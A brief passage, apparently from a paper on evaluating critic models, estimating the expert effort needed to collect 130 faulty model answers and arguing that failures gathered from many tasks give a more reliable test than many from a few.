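Collecting 130 faulty answers would take about 18 hours of expert work at ReaLMistake's rate and about 420 hours at Hard2Verify's. If only 5% of answers were faulty, someone would have to check about 2,600 to find 130, assuming the checker missed no errors.

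These numbers are valid only if the errors are independent. If the 130 errors came from only 20 tasks, a critic might catch or miss most of the errors in a task together, and the developers would need a larger set. Collecting failed answers from many tasks is therefore better than collecting many from the same few.
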